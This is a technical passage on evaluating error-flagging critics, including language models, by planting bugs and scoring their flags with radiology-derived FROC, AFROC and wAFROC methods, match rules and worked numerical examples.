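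Because the weights within each program must add up to one, they rank the errors in that program but can't make one program matter more than another. An unclosed file that is the only error in its program gets a weight of 1, which is more than the reversed comparison gets when it shares a program with other errors. An investigator who cares mainly about serious errors should report the detection rate for those separately.

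### A confidence rating for each flag

*Empirical plots from FROC data* accepts any ordered set of values, such as grades from 1 to 4 or percentages, as long as higher values mean greater suspicion. The FDA mentions 7-point and 100-point scales for ROC-type analysis. A finer scale is useful only if the critic uses more than a few of its values. If a critic gives every flag a 4, the ratings produce a single point instead of a curve.

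The analysis applies one threshold to all outputs, so a 3 on one program has to mean the same as a 3 on another. Asking the critic to rank its flags within each program is therefore not enough, because the top flag on a sound program may be very weak. Written definitions of the ratings help. For example, a 4 might mean "I would change this line without checking further" and a 1 might mean "worth a second look". The FDA also recommends training readers on the scale with normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set.

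People easily confuse how sure they are that something is a problem with how serious it would be. A critic may be sure of a trivial error and unsure of a serious one, so the form should ask about confidence and seriousness separately. It should also ask which flags the critic would send to the author, because the investigator can't reliably infer this from the ratings. One critic might send a flag rated 2, while another might send only those rated 4 or higher. The FDA makes a similar request of radiologists, who may first decide whether to recall the patient and then give a rating consistent with that decision.

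An investigator can obtain ratings from a language model in at least three ways. The simplest is to ask the model to state a number beside each flag. This takes almost no extra work, but if the model writes "90%" beside nearly everything, the ratings barely separate the flags. The investigator can also show the model one flag at a time, ask whether the flag is correct, and record the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes". This gives a much finer scale, but not every provider releases these probabilities. If the model reasons at length before answering, that reasoning may also determine the answer in advance, leaving most probabilities close to 0 or 1.

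The third way is to run the critic several times and rate each flag by the share of runs that raise it. If seven runs out of ten object to the loop at line 12, that flag gets 0.7. The investigator has to pay for ten runs and decide when two differently worded flags are the same. If she pools the flags from all ten runs, she is evaluating a different critic with a longer list, which will include many flags that only one run raised. To evaluate a critic that users will run once, she should score the flags from one run and use the other nine only to rate them.

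Venkat and Anjali (2026) used repeated runs in this second way in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* They rated whole answers instead of flags, so their results are only indirect evidence for critique. Their system turns questions in English into database queries. GPT-5.1 answered each question five times, and the first answer's rating was the share of all five runs that returned its result. On Spider, a public set of test questions, these ratings gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.749, so a right answer outranked a wrong one in about three pairs out of four.

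The same study tested models as judges of the answers. A judge that looked for faults in each answer was worse than agreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones in every evaluation. A judge that gave the probability that an answer was right had mixed results alone, but averaging its number with agreement raised the area on Spider to 0.837. Venkat and Anjali added this test after review, and the gain was smaller when they counted an answer as right only if its result matched the reference. Their main results also depend on a model's grading of the answers, since human annotators checked only ten of the Spider answers.

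They cite a study by Richardson that found the opposite ranking, with areas of about 0.61 to 0.68 for signals that included agreement between runs and 0.72 to 0.78 for a model acting as judge. The two studies used different models, prompts and standards of correctness, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. Someone evaluating critiques would do better to collect both kinds of rating in a pilot and see which ranks her own flags better.

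A model may make the same mistake every time, and measuring agreement over more runs can't fix this. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a query that counts an organization's sites in one state by looking at the location column. It returns 2, but the true number is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago. Similarly, if a critic misreads a correct line in every run, it will raise the same false flag each time, and that flag will get the highest possible rating.

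The investigator can check how well the ratings order the flags by comparing every matched flag with every unmatched one. The critic of the sixty-line program rated its matched flags 3 and 2 and its unmatched flags 4 and 1, so the matched flag had the higher rating in two of the four pairs, no better than chance. A real check needs many programs, and it does not account for the bugs that the critic missed.

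### Saying what is worth reporting

A critic can be right about a line and still earn an unmatched flag. If the investigator planted only bugs that change a program's behaviour, a reviewer who also comments on clumsy variable names will seem less accurate than one who ignores them. Their scores differ because they interpreted the request differently. Confidence ratings won't remove this difference, because the first reviewer may be quite certain that the names are clumsy.

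Radiology studies deal with this by defining the target. In *75% radiation dose reduction using deep learning reconstruction on low-dose chest CT*, three radiologists had to locate solid or partly solid nodules of at least 6 mm, and their confidence ratings referred to such nodules. Readers in the trial that AuntMinnieEurope described were told to ignore calcified lesions and very small ones.

For the sixty-line program, the instruction might read, "Report anything that could make the program crash, return a wrong result or leave a file open. Ignore style, naming and speed." Every planted error must meet this definition. If the investigator omits the words about open files, a critic who notices the bug at line 47 may reasonably decide not to mention it, and the study will record a miss.

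## Deciding whether a flag has found a planted error

After the critic has read the test set, the investigator needs a match rule to decide which of its flags found which planted errors. Radiology usually uses a distance called the acceptance radius. A mark within that distance of a lesion's centre counts as finding the lesion, and every other mark is unmatched.

### How much the radius matters

A larger radius improves a reader's results even though the reader has done nothing differently, because each extra mark inside the circle usually adds one lesion found and removes one wrong mark. In *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free-response studies* (2007), Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms called the choice of radius arbitrary and looked for a way to do without it. They distinguished "perceptual hits", marks a reader makes on seeing the lesion, from "perceptual misses", marks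 made on seeing something else that resembles one. They illustrated this with 15 imaginary marks, seven hits and eight misses. A circle that contains three of the hits and one of the misses gives a score of four lesions found and 11 wrong marks. That score credits one miss that fell inside the circle by luck and counts four inaccurately placed hits as wrong.

Nobody can tell from a single mark what the reader saw, but the pattern of many marks allows an estimate. The team lined up all the lesions at a common centre and measured how far each mark fell from it. They then fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, a narrow one for the hits and a broad one for the misses:

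*p*(*r*) = α *g*(*r*, σ₁) + (1 − α) *g*(*r*, σ₂), where *g*(*r*, σ) = exp(−*r*² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here *r* is the distance from the lesion's centre, α is the share of marks that are hits, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two spreads. For three experienced mammographers, the estimated spreads were 0.14° and 3.2° of visual angle, and α was 0.53. The table compares the number of marks that a 1° radius would count as hits with the model's estimate of the number of hits.

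| Readers | Marks made | Marks within 1° of a lesion | Estimated hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mammographers | 113 | 71 | 60 |
| Three more experienced residents | 104 | 52 | 42 |
| Three less experienced residents | 73 | 36 | 32 |

The radius overstates every group's success, though not equally. The two groups of residents differ by 16 finds under the radius and by 10 under the model. Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms called their results preliminary because the dataset was small, and the model fitted the least experienced group poorly.

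The radius matters less when good marks land close to the lesion and wrong ones land far away. *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks* applied the same method to marks from computer-aided detection software and found that the usual and perceptual curves agreed well in most cases. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies*, had 21 radiologists read 80 chest radiographs, half of them with nodules. At least 70% of the marks fell within 10 pixels of the centre for small nodules, 20 pixels for medium ones and 30 for large ones. Only one of the 72 marks the team inspected that lay less than 50 pixels from a nodule's centre was outside the nodule's border. They recommend basing the radius on the larger lesions.

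Neighbouring lesions limit how large the radius can be. In *Endoleak detection with photon-counting detector CT at various radiation doses*, Huber, Szucs-Farkas and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to find simulated leaks around a stent in a model artery. They set the radius at 5 mm because a mark 6 mm off would have left room for another large leak between the mark and the real one. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* had observers look for spheres 3 mm across and used a radius of 2 mm, which is the sphere's radius plus half a millimetre for imprecise clicking.

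When readers or programs outline an area instead of marking a point, the rule has to measure overlap. Kallergi, Carney and Gaviria (1999), in *Evaluating the performance of detection algorithms in digital mammography*, tried several rules and found that the choice could make software look better or worse than it was. The most realistic rule required the detected area to cover at least half of the true area and to be no more than four times its size. Without the upper limit, a program could outline the whole breast and get credit for finding every tumour.

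The FDA lists overlap, distance between centres and boundaries, and reviewers' judgment as possible bases for scoring, but does not say which is best. It asks companies to explain why they chose their rule. If people do the matching, it also asks how many there were, what qualifications and instructions they had, and how the company dealt with their disagreements.

### Matching places in text and code

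Distance means much less in a program than on an x-ray. Lines 12 and 13 may have nothing to do with each other, while lines 12 and 47 may depend on the same variable. So the simplest rule for text requires the flag and the planted error to be in the same unit, such as a line, sentence, step or function. ProcessBench, an early benchmark of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, used a similar rule. The critic named the first wrong step, and its answer counted as correct if human experts had chosen the same step.

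Larger units make lucky matches more common. The sixty-line program has bugs at lines 12, 31 and 47, so a critic who flags a line at random has a 5% chance of hitting one exactly. If the rule accepts any flag within five lines of a bug, 33 of the 60 lines count and the chance rises to 55%. If it accepts any flag in the same function, the chance is 50%. The investigator can measure how often lucky matches occur by scoring each program's flags against the errors she planted in a different program of similar length. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) reports a "chance floor" for a similar reason. Its software checks whether a model's solution to an engineering problem contains the expected intermediate values, and some values appear by coincidence. The weaker models' wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the expected values, compared with a floor of at most 17.5%.

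Another approach is to have the critic quote the faulty passage, and then to compare the quotation with the passage that contains the planted error. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *FLAWS* with 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one error that a language model had inserted to undermine a main claim. Some papers appear twice, with a different error each time. To score similarity, they count the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one passage into the other, divide by the length of the longer passage, and subtract the result from 1. If a critic misquotes three words of a ten-word sentence, the score is 0.7. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

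The comparison also covers every run of consecutive sentences within each passage, so a critic that quotes slightly too much or too little still gets credit. But this means a critic that quoted the whole paper would score a perfect match. Xi and colleagues prevented this by allowing at most ten excerpts per paper, none longer than the longest passage affected by the error. Kallergi's upper limit on area serves the same purpose.

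GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten excerpts and 19.2% with its top three. The excerpt limit also affected the order of the weaker critics. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three excerpts (15.7% to 12.6%) but fewer with ten (19.8% to 21.5%). All of these are 2025 models, so the results are more useful for understanding the scoring than for judging current critics.

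Because this rule compares passages, it credits a critic who quotes the right sentence for a bad reason. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter using *TRAIL*, a set of 148 records of AI agents working on research and programming tasks, in which human annotators marked 841 errors. The agents made the errors themselves, so these are not planted errors in the strict sense. A critic must give each error's location and choose its type from a list of more than 20. The scores below come from the research tasks.

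| Critic | Location correct | Location and type both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.546 | 0.183 |
| o3 | 0.535 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.372 | 0.100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.204 | 0.047 |

When flags are scored on location alone, o3 is far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the error type must also match, o3 falls slightly behind Flash, though the difference is too small to show that Flash is better.

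Requiring a critic to name the right error type may be too strict. In one TRAIL example, an agent printed an entire output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. The annotators labeled this a "context handling failure". A critic could reasonably choose "instruction non-compliance", which is also on the list, but would lose the credit. Nearly every model scored zero on context handling failures. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that these errors demand advanced reasoning, but overlapping labels could also partly explain the scores.

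The joint score also depends on its denominator. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the score as the fraction of *reported* errors that match in both location and type. Under that definition, a wrong flag lowers the score but a missed error does not, so a critic can improve its score by reporting only the errors it is sure of. Published location scores have risen since TRAIL appeared. *AgentCompass* (2025) reports location scores of 0.657 on the research tasks and 0.250 on the programming tasks for its own system.

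### People and models as matchers

The most direct rule is to ask whether the flag describes the planted error. This takes judgment, and people don't always agree. Xi and colleagues had three machine-learning researchers decide whether each of five critics had found the planted errors in 29 papers. Two of the three judged each paper independently, and the pairs disagreed on 32 of 285 decisions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. An automatic matcher can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other.

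For the main results, Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if either the similarity score or a model judge accepted the match. They checked this method against the 253 decisions on which both human judges agreed, including 63 accepted matches. The reported precision and recall imply that the automatic method accepted 62 of these 63 and about six others, which would raise the critics' apparent success rate from 25% to 27%. That is good agreement, but the check leaves out the 32 disputed decisions, which were probably the hardest.

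Gull and colleagues found something similar when experts labelled 300 solutions step by step. Simple numerical matching reached an F1 score of 0.926 against the experts' labels. (F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches the method finds.) Sending the leftover cases to a model judge raised the score to 0.958. Both scores may be slightly optimistic because the team had tuned the method on the same solutions. On solutions from other models, experts confirmed 83 of 98 rulings by the judge that a solution had reached an expected value.

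Model judges do much worse when they have to find the error themselves. The same team planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers, and four model judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. A matching judge has an easier task because it can be told what the error is. The investigator should therefore give it the original passage, the altered passage and a sentence describing the error, and ask about one flag at a time.

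Random matching mistakes shrink the measured difference between two critics, but a judge that favours one critic's style can create a false one. In FLAWS, the judge was the same model that had planted the error, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models were also among the critics. It is safer to use a judge from a different developer, hide the critics' names, have two people match a sample of each critic's flags, and report agreement separately for each critic. As a related precaution, Huber's team had two people who had not read the scans classify the marks.

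### Flags that are only partly right

Most disputes about whether a flag matches a planted error concern a few kinds of flag, and they are easier to settle with two rules than with one. The *loose rule* accepts a flag that points to the same function, paragraph or step as the planted error. The *strict rule* also requires the flag to describe the same defect.

A flag can mark the right place for the wrong reason. Suppose the critic flags line 31 because a variable name is confusing, but the planted bug there is a reversed comparison. This flag matches only under the loose rule. To apply the strict rule, the investigator can imagine that the programmer does exactly what the flag asks. Renaming the variable leaves the comparison reversed, so the critic hasn't found the bug. Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms needed a statistical model to separate lucky marks from real finds because a radiologist's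 mark comes with no explanation. Most flags do come with one, which the investigator can read. The loose rule is still informative, since a programmer who goes to line 31 to check the complaint about the name may notice the real bug.

A critic may correctly say that a comparison is reversed but wrongly place it on line 29. Language models are likely to make this kind of mistake. Xi and colleagues cite research showing that models cannot reliably give the position of a passage as numbers, and they searched for quoted text instead. Critics should therefore quote the code they object to. Before matching begins, someone who doesn't know where the planted errors are should correct the line number of any flag whose quotation appears in only one place. If the flag quotes nothing and the program contains several comparisons, the critic's line number stands.

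When two flags report the same planted error, the investigator matches the one with the higher confidence rating and counts the duplicate as neither a find nor a wrong flag. If she counted duplicates as finds, a critic that reported the loop bug four times would get four finds in a program with only three bugs. If she counted them as wrong, she would penalize true statements. She can report the number of duplicates separately because they take time to read. Two different complaints about one function are not duplicates. The one that describes the planted defect gets the match, or the higher-rated one if neither describes it. The other is unmatched under both rules.

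A flag should match at most one error, and a flag that points to nothing smaller than the whole program should match none. "The logic in this program needs careful checking" is true of the sixty-line program and covers all three bugs, but it gives the programmer almost no help. If a critic writes one long comment that correctly describes the loop, the comparison and the unclosed file, the investigator should split it into three flags before matching and give each the original rating. She should split wrong comments in the same way, because otherwise a critic could make three false claims in one comment and have them counted as one.

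### Consequences and omissions

A critic may flag a consequence of a planted error, such as the wrong total at line 20, without noticing the loop at line 12 that causes it. Xi and colleagues gave full credit in such cases. They asked a model to list every passage affected by the planted error and accepted a match with any passage on the list. This is fair to a critic who notices that something is wrong, but each passage added to the list makes a lucky match more likely.

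The investigator can test whether a complaint is about a consequence of a planted bug by comparing the faulty program with the original. If the total is wrong in the faulty version and right in the original, the planted bugs caused the problem, and reversing them one at a time will show which. The flag then counts as a match under the loose rule, even if it points to another function. Under the strict rule, the critic has to identify the cause to get credit, and the investigator should count a flag on a consequence as neither a find nor an unmatched flag, and report how many there were.

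Omissions are harder to match because the missing material has no location. Suppose the investigator deletes a check that rejects negative numbers. A critic who notices might flag the top of the function, the line where a negative number causes trouble, or the place that calls the function. All three are sensible, so the match should depend on what the critic describes as missing rather than where the flag is placed. The same test can be used with both the loose and the strict rule.

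ENGTRACE has a procedure that is useful when the planted error is a deletion. Its judge receives the name and value of each expected quantity that automatic matching did not find, and rules that the solution reached it, did not need it, or left it out. A critique study could give its judge a list of the deleted items and ask whether the critic reported each one missing. As the "not needed" ruling suggests, an investigator can easily delete something that was unnecessary. If she deletes a check for negative numbers but another function already rejects them, the program still works, and a critic who says nothing is right. Before the study begins, she should find an input that makes the altered program fail. For an essay or a paper, an expert can confirm that the argument no longer works without the deleted passage.

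### Real flaws that nobody planted

A critic may also find a real flaw that was in the output before any errors were planted. Because this could unfairly penalize a good critic, Xi and colleagues used only papers accepted at a leading 2025 machine-learning conference. Peer review makes such flaws less common but does not remove them. Careful annotation can miss flaws too. *AgentCompass* refers to valid errors its system detected that TRAIL's annotators had not marked.

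If a complaint is just as true of the original output as of the altered version, it is not about the planted error, and an expert has to decide whether it describes a real flaw. The expert should not know which critic made the complaint. The investigator can also mix in some flags that describe planted errors, to see whether the expert recognizes a real flaw. Gull and colleagues ran a similar check on the reviewers of their problem templates. Each reviewer received 30 templates mixed with four that contained planted defects, and every reviewer rejected all four.

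The same project suggests that models cannot yet safely replace experts in this job. Three model judges screened the templates first, and a majority of the experts then rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the models had passed.

If the investigator confirms that a flag on a faulty output marks a real flaw that wasn't planted, she should remove the flag from the unmatched count but not add the flaw to the list of planted errors. She doesn't know how many other unplanted flaws the output contains, and if she adds only those that critics reported, the list will depend on who took part. If she confirms a flaw in a supposedly clean output, she should repair the output and have every critic read it again, or drop it for all of them.

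Checking every unmatched flag can take a lot of expert time. If a critic raises 200 unmatched flags on faulty programs, an expert could check a random 50. If 10 of those are real flaws, about 40 of the 200 probably are, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 60. But the expert should check every flag on the clean programs, because a single flag can determine whether a program counts as a false alarm.

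### When the rule decides the winner

Suppose two critics read 100 programs, each with one planted bug, and each critic writes 100 flags. No two flags from the same critic concern the same bug. Critic A is good at finding the faulty function but often misdiagnoses the bug. Critic B points to the right function less often but usually diagnoses the bug correctly when it does.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
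|---|---|---|
| Flags in the same function as the bug | 70 | 60 |
| Flags that also describe the bug | 40 | 55 |
| Loose rule: bugs found | 70% | 60% |
| Loose rule: unmatched flags | 30 | 40 |
| Strict rule: bugs found | 40% | 55% |
| Strict rule: unmatched flags | 60 | 45 |

A finds more bugs and makes fewer wrong flags under the loose rule, but B does better on both counts under the strict rule. Both comparisons reverse because each reclassified flag changes both numbers, just as a mark does when the acceptance radius changes. An investigator who reported only one rule could truthfully present either critic as clearly superior, depending on the rule chosen.

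She should therefore define both rules before the study and report the results under each. If the critics rank in the same order under both, the ranking does not depend on which rule she chooses. If the order changes, she could give programmers the flags that match only under the loose rule, 30 from A and five from B, and see how often they find the real bug. If they find it from most of A's 30 flags, the loose rule is closer to how people will use the critic. The strict rule is closer if they see that the explanation is wrong and move on.

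## Computing the curves and the summary score

After matching, the investigator knows which flags matched a planted error and how the critic rated each flag. She computes curves from these records, then reduces the curves to a single number for each critic, called the figure of merit. Researchers have proposed several figures of merit, and the choice between them can reverse the ranking of two critics.

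The curves and summary score can be computed by hand for a small study in which critics A and B read eight programs. Four programs are clean (C1 to C4) and four are faulty (F1 to F4), with one, one, two and four planted bugs respectively. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a dash marks a bug that the critic missed.

| Program | A: planted bugs | A: unmatched flags | B: planted bugs | B: unmatched flags |
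|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | | none | | 2, 1, 1 |
| C2 | | none | | 3, 2, 1 |
| C3 | | none | | 2, 2, 1 |
| C4 | | 2 | | 4, 2, 1 |
| F1 | - | 3 | 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| F2 | 4 | none | 4 | 2, 1, 1 |
| F3 | 5, - | none | 5, 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| F4 | 4, 3, 2, - | none | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 |

A wrote seven flags, of which five found a bug. B found all eight bugs but wrote 32 flags to do it.

### Three fractions

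The curves use three fractions, which the investigator computes at every threshold *t* by counting only the flags rated *t* or higher:

LLF(*t*) = matched flags rated *t* or higher / planted errors

NLF(*t*) = unmatched flags rated *t* or higher / all outputs

FPF(*t*) = clean outputs with at least one flag rated *t* or higher / clean outputs

The denominators in this study are eight bugs, eight programs and four clean programs. A's wrong flag on F1 raises A's NLF but can't affect its FPF, because F1 is faulty and FPF counts only clean programs.

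| Lowest rating counted | A: LLF | A: NLF | A: FPF | B: LLF | B: NLF | B: FPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With every flag counted, B finds more bugs (an LLF of 1 against 0.625) but also makes twelve times as many wrong flags (an NLF of 3 against 0.25). Comparing the critics with a single score therefore requires weighing bugs found against wrong flags.

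### Four curves

The FROC curve plots LLF against NLF. Each row of the table gives one point, and straight lines join the points. The curve ends at the last point, which is (0.25, 0.625) for A and (3, 1) for B.

The inferred-ROC curve does not depend on where the flags are. Each program's score is the rating of its highest-rated flag, matched or not, and the curve plots the share of faulty programs scoring at or above each threshold against FPF.

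The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve plots LLF, the vertical axis of the FROC curve, against FPF, the horizontal axis of the ROC curve. Bunch and colleagues anticipated it in 1977, and Chakraborty named it in 1989. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty recalls that Swensson disliked the word "alternative" and says he would have chosen a more meaningful name had he known how important the plot would become.

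The weighted version, wAFROC, replaces LLF with a weighted fraction:

wLLF(*t*) = total weight of the errors flagged at *t* or higher / faulty outputs

The weights within each faulty program add up to one, and in this example they are equal. A found none of the errors in F1, all of them in F2, half in F3 and three quarters in F4, so its final wLLF is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 4, or 0.5625. B's final wLLF is 1. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* used this curve to compare a neural network with human readers.

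Neither axis of the last three curves can exceed 1, and each curve ends with a straight line from its last observed point to the corner at (1, 1). The areas under the four curves are:

| Area under the curve | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred ROC | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| FROC | 0.125 | 2.63 |
| AFROC | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| wAFROC (equal weights) | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A gets a perfect ROC area although it missed three of the eight bugs. Its highest rating on every faulty program is at least 3, and its only flag on a clean program is rated 2, so it ranks all the faulty programs above all the clean ones. But its flag on F1 was on a correct line. Without that flag, its ROC area would be 0.84, the same as B's.

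Researchers sometimes use the ROC area to check a location-based score, as in *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection*. Here the ROC area would support the wAFROC ranking, since A ranks first on both, but it would do so partly for the wrong reason.

### Why the FROC area rewards wrong flags

B scores 21 times as high as A by FROC area because the horizontal axis has no upper limit, so every wrong flag extends the curve to the right and adds area. In the last step of B's curve, from 1.375 to 3, B adds thirteen wrong flags and finds no more bugs, but the step still contributes 1.625 of B's total area of 2.63.

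*Empirical plots from FROC data* gives a formula for computing the same area without drawing the curve. The investigator compares every unmatched flag with every planted error, awards one point if the error has the higher rating and half a point for a tie, and divides the total by the number of outputs times the number of errors. This divisor stays at 64 however many wrong flags there are, so each new one can add points without increasing the divisor. An ordinary average would divide by the number of comparisons, which grows with every wrong flag. A wrong flag that B rates 1 ranks below all eight bugs, so it adds eight points and raises the area by 0.125. A confident wrong flag adds less, so the area rises most for wrong flags that the critic itself considers weak.

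Critic A could raise the area under its curve from 0.125 to 7.94 by adding 100 pointless flags rated 1. A perfect critic, who finds every bug and makes no wrong flags, scores zero because the curve is a vertical line.

The problem also appears in real readings. *Empirical plots from FROC data* compares the FROC and ROC areas of four readers under five imaging conditions, using a dataset from Zanca and colleagues. Across the 20 combinations of reader and condition, the two areas were almost unrelated, and the fitted line sloped slightly downwards (R² = 0.03). The combination with the largest FROC area had the twelfth-largest ROC area, and the one with the smallest FROC area had the fifth-largest. The AFROC and ROC areas agreed much better (R² = 0.73). Chakraborty treats the ROC area as the gold standard in this comparison, which a supporter of location scoring need not accept. But the FROC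 area gives a perfect critic a score of zero, which is reason enough to reject it.

Extending the curves to a common endpoint would not help. B's curve is already past 1 on the horizontal axis, so a line back to (1, 1) would be meaningless. The investigator cannot extend A's curve to the right either, because there is no record of the suspicions A did not report, as the earlier chapter *Empirical plots* explains.

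The area under the FROC curve is a bad summary score, but the curve is still worth drawing because it shows how many wrong flags someone must read at each level of detection.

### The wAFROC area as a comparison of ratings

The AFROC area avoids the problem because FPF cannot exceed 1 and wrong flags on clean programs can only lower the score. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* tested software for detecting brain lesions and used the AFROC curve because its area has a fixed upper limit.

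The wAFROC area also has a meaning in terms of ratings, like the one that Hanley and McNeil gave for the ROC area. Pick a clean output at random, and then a faulty output. From the faulty output pick one planted error, with a chance equal to its weight. The area is the probability that the error has a higher rating than the highest-rated flag on the clean output, with ties counting half. Missed errors and unflagged clean outputs rank below every rating and tie with each other. As a formula:

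wAFROC area = (1 / *K*₁*K*₂) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ *W*ⱼₗ ψ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼₗ)

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of clean and faulty outputs, *x*ᵢ is the highest rating on clean output *i*, and *y*ⱼₗ and *W*ⱼₗ are the rating and weight of error *l* in faulty output *j*. The function ψ equals 1 if *y* is greater than *x*, ½ if they are equal and 0 if *y* is smaller. For the unweighted AFROC area, the investigator gives every error the same weight and divides by the total number of errors instead of *K*₂.

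The highest ratings on the four clean programs are none, none, none and 2 for A, and 2, 3, 2 and 4 for B. A rated one bug in F3 as 5, which beats all four clean programs and earns 4 points. It missed the other, which ties with three unflagged programs and loses to C4, for 1.5 points. The average for F3 is 2.75. The same calculation for every faulty program gives:

| Faulty program | A's points (of 4) | B's points (of 4) |
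|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| F2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| F3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| F4 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Total (of 16) | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| wAFROC area | 0.72 | 0.66 |

B found every bug in F4 but earned fewer points there than A, which missed one, because B rated two of the bugs 2. That is no higher than its top flag on any clean program, so its ratings don't separate those two bugs from its false alarms. B earned more points on F1 because it found the only bug, which A missed.

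F4 contains half of the bugs, so it accounts for half of the unweighted AFROC area but only a quarter of the weighted one. B's deficit is therefore 0.16 without weights and 0.06 with them.

A gap of 0.06 on this scale is smaller than the same gap between two ROC areas. Useful ROC areas lie between 0.5 and 1, whereas wAFROC areas can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Meanings of FROC figures of merit*, another chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, compares this to measuring a temperature difference in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. (Eight programs would be far too few to establish a difference of this size in any case.)

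The same chapter mentions that journal reviewers have held up papers because the meaning of the AFROC area was "not intuitively clear". Chakraborty replies, correctly, that nobody can test such a complaint, but an investigator still has to explain the score to people who will act on it. The best short explanation is probably "If you pick a bug and a clean program at random, critic A rates the bug higher about 72% of the time, counting ties as half". This leaves out the weights, and the listener may not realize how many of the comparisons are ties between a missed bug and an unflagged program.

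### Critics who give no ratings

Many critics return a plain list. Every flag then has the same rating, and the curve has just one observed point, at the final FPF and wLLF. Writing *F* for FPF and *L* for wLLF, the area has two parts. The first is a triangle under the line from (0, 0) to (*F*, *L*), with an area of *FL*/2. The second lies under the line from (*F*, *L*) to (1, 1). Its width is 1 − *F* and its average height is (1 + *L*)/2, so its area is (1 − *F*)(1 + *L*)/2. Adding them gives

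*FL*/2 + (1 + *L* − *F* − *FL*)/2 = (1 + *L* − *F*)/2

The *FL* terms cancel, leaving a score of (1 + weighted share of errors found − share of clean outputs flagged)/2. Without ratings, A would score (1 + 0.5625 − 0.25)/2, or 0.66, and B would score (1 + 1 − 1)/2, or 0.5. Ratings raise A's score by 0.06 and B's by 0.16. They help B more because the bugs it finds usually have higher ratings than its false alarms, a difference that isn't visible in a list without ratings.

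Under this formula, finding an extra 10% of the errors exactly offsets flagging an extra 10% of the clean outputs. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 programs in real use contain one bug each, and the rest contain none. Raising both rates by ten percentage points would find five more bugs and flag 95 more clean programs without changing the score. A team that would not accept 19 more false alarms for each extra bug found should not rely on this score alone. Confidence ratings do not fix this, because the area averages over all thresholds and does not depend on how common errors are in use or how serious each kind of mistake is.

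### Half marks for silence

A critic that always returns an empty list has *L* = 0 and *F* = 0, and scores 0.5. A critic that finds every error but also flags every clean output has *L* = 1 and *F* = 1, and scores 0.5 as well if it gives no ratings.

Chakraborty uses the example of an expert radiologist to defend giving a score of 0.5 to a reader who marks nothing. The radiologist sees nothing suspicious in the normal images, which takes skill, because a less experienced reader would mistake harmless variations in anatomy for lesions. The lesions in the other images are so faint that even she can't see them, so she marks nothing there either. He argues that she deserves credit for leaving the normal images alone, and that a better radiologist who also finds some of the lesions will score above 0.5.

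He also calls it a serious misconception to read 0.5 on an AFROC curve as chance performance, as one would on an ROC curve. A reader who marks every normal image and never hits a lesion scores 0, a reader who marks nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1.

This defence works for the expert because we know that she looked. A radiologist who never looked at the images would get the same score, as would a program that prints an empty list without reading its input. Restraint is valuable when a critic can also report real errors, but a critic that never reports anything gives no evidence that it can. Its reports are worthless to a user because they are identical for clean and faulty outputs. An investigator should therefore treat 0.5 as the score to beat, even though it isn't the score for guessing.

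A critic that scores below 0.5 can still be useful. One that gives no ratings, finds 40% of the bugs and flags 50% of the clean programs scores 0.45, less than the 0.5 for an empty list. A programmer who can dismiss a wrong flag in five minutes would probably prefer that critic to no review.

The summary score credits silence through the area under the final straight line. For A, this area is 0.59 of the total of 0.72. For B it is zero, because B flagged every clean program. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, point out that the individual points on the line have no clinical meaning, since no threshold produces them. They leave the line out when they draw confidence limits around the curve but keep its area in the summary score. Chakraborty keeps the area because a perfect reader's curve runs straight up and then along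 the top, so all of its area lies under the final line. Without that area, a perfect reader would again score zero.

### One nitpick or twenty

The wAFROC area has a more serious weakness for critique research. On each clean output, only the highest-rated flag affects the area, so the critic can add any number of equal or lower-rated flags there without reducing its score. Unmatched flags on faulty outputs don't count at all.

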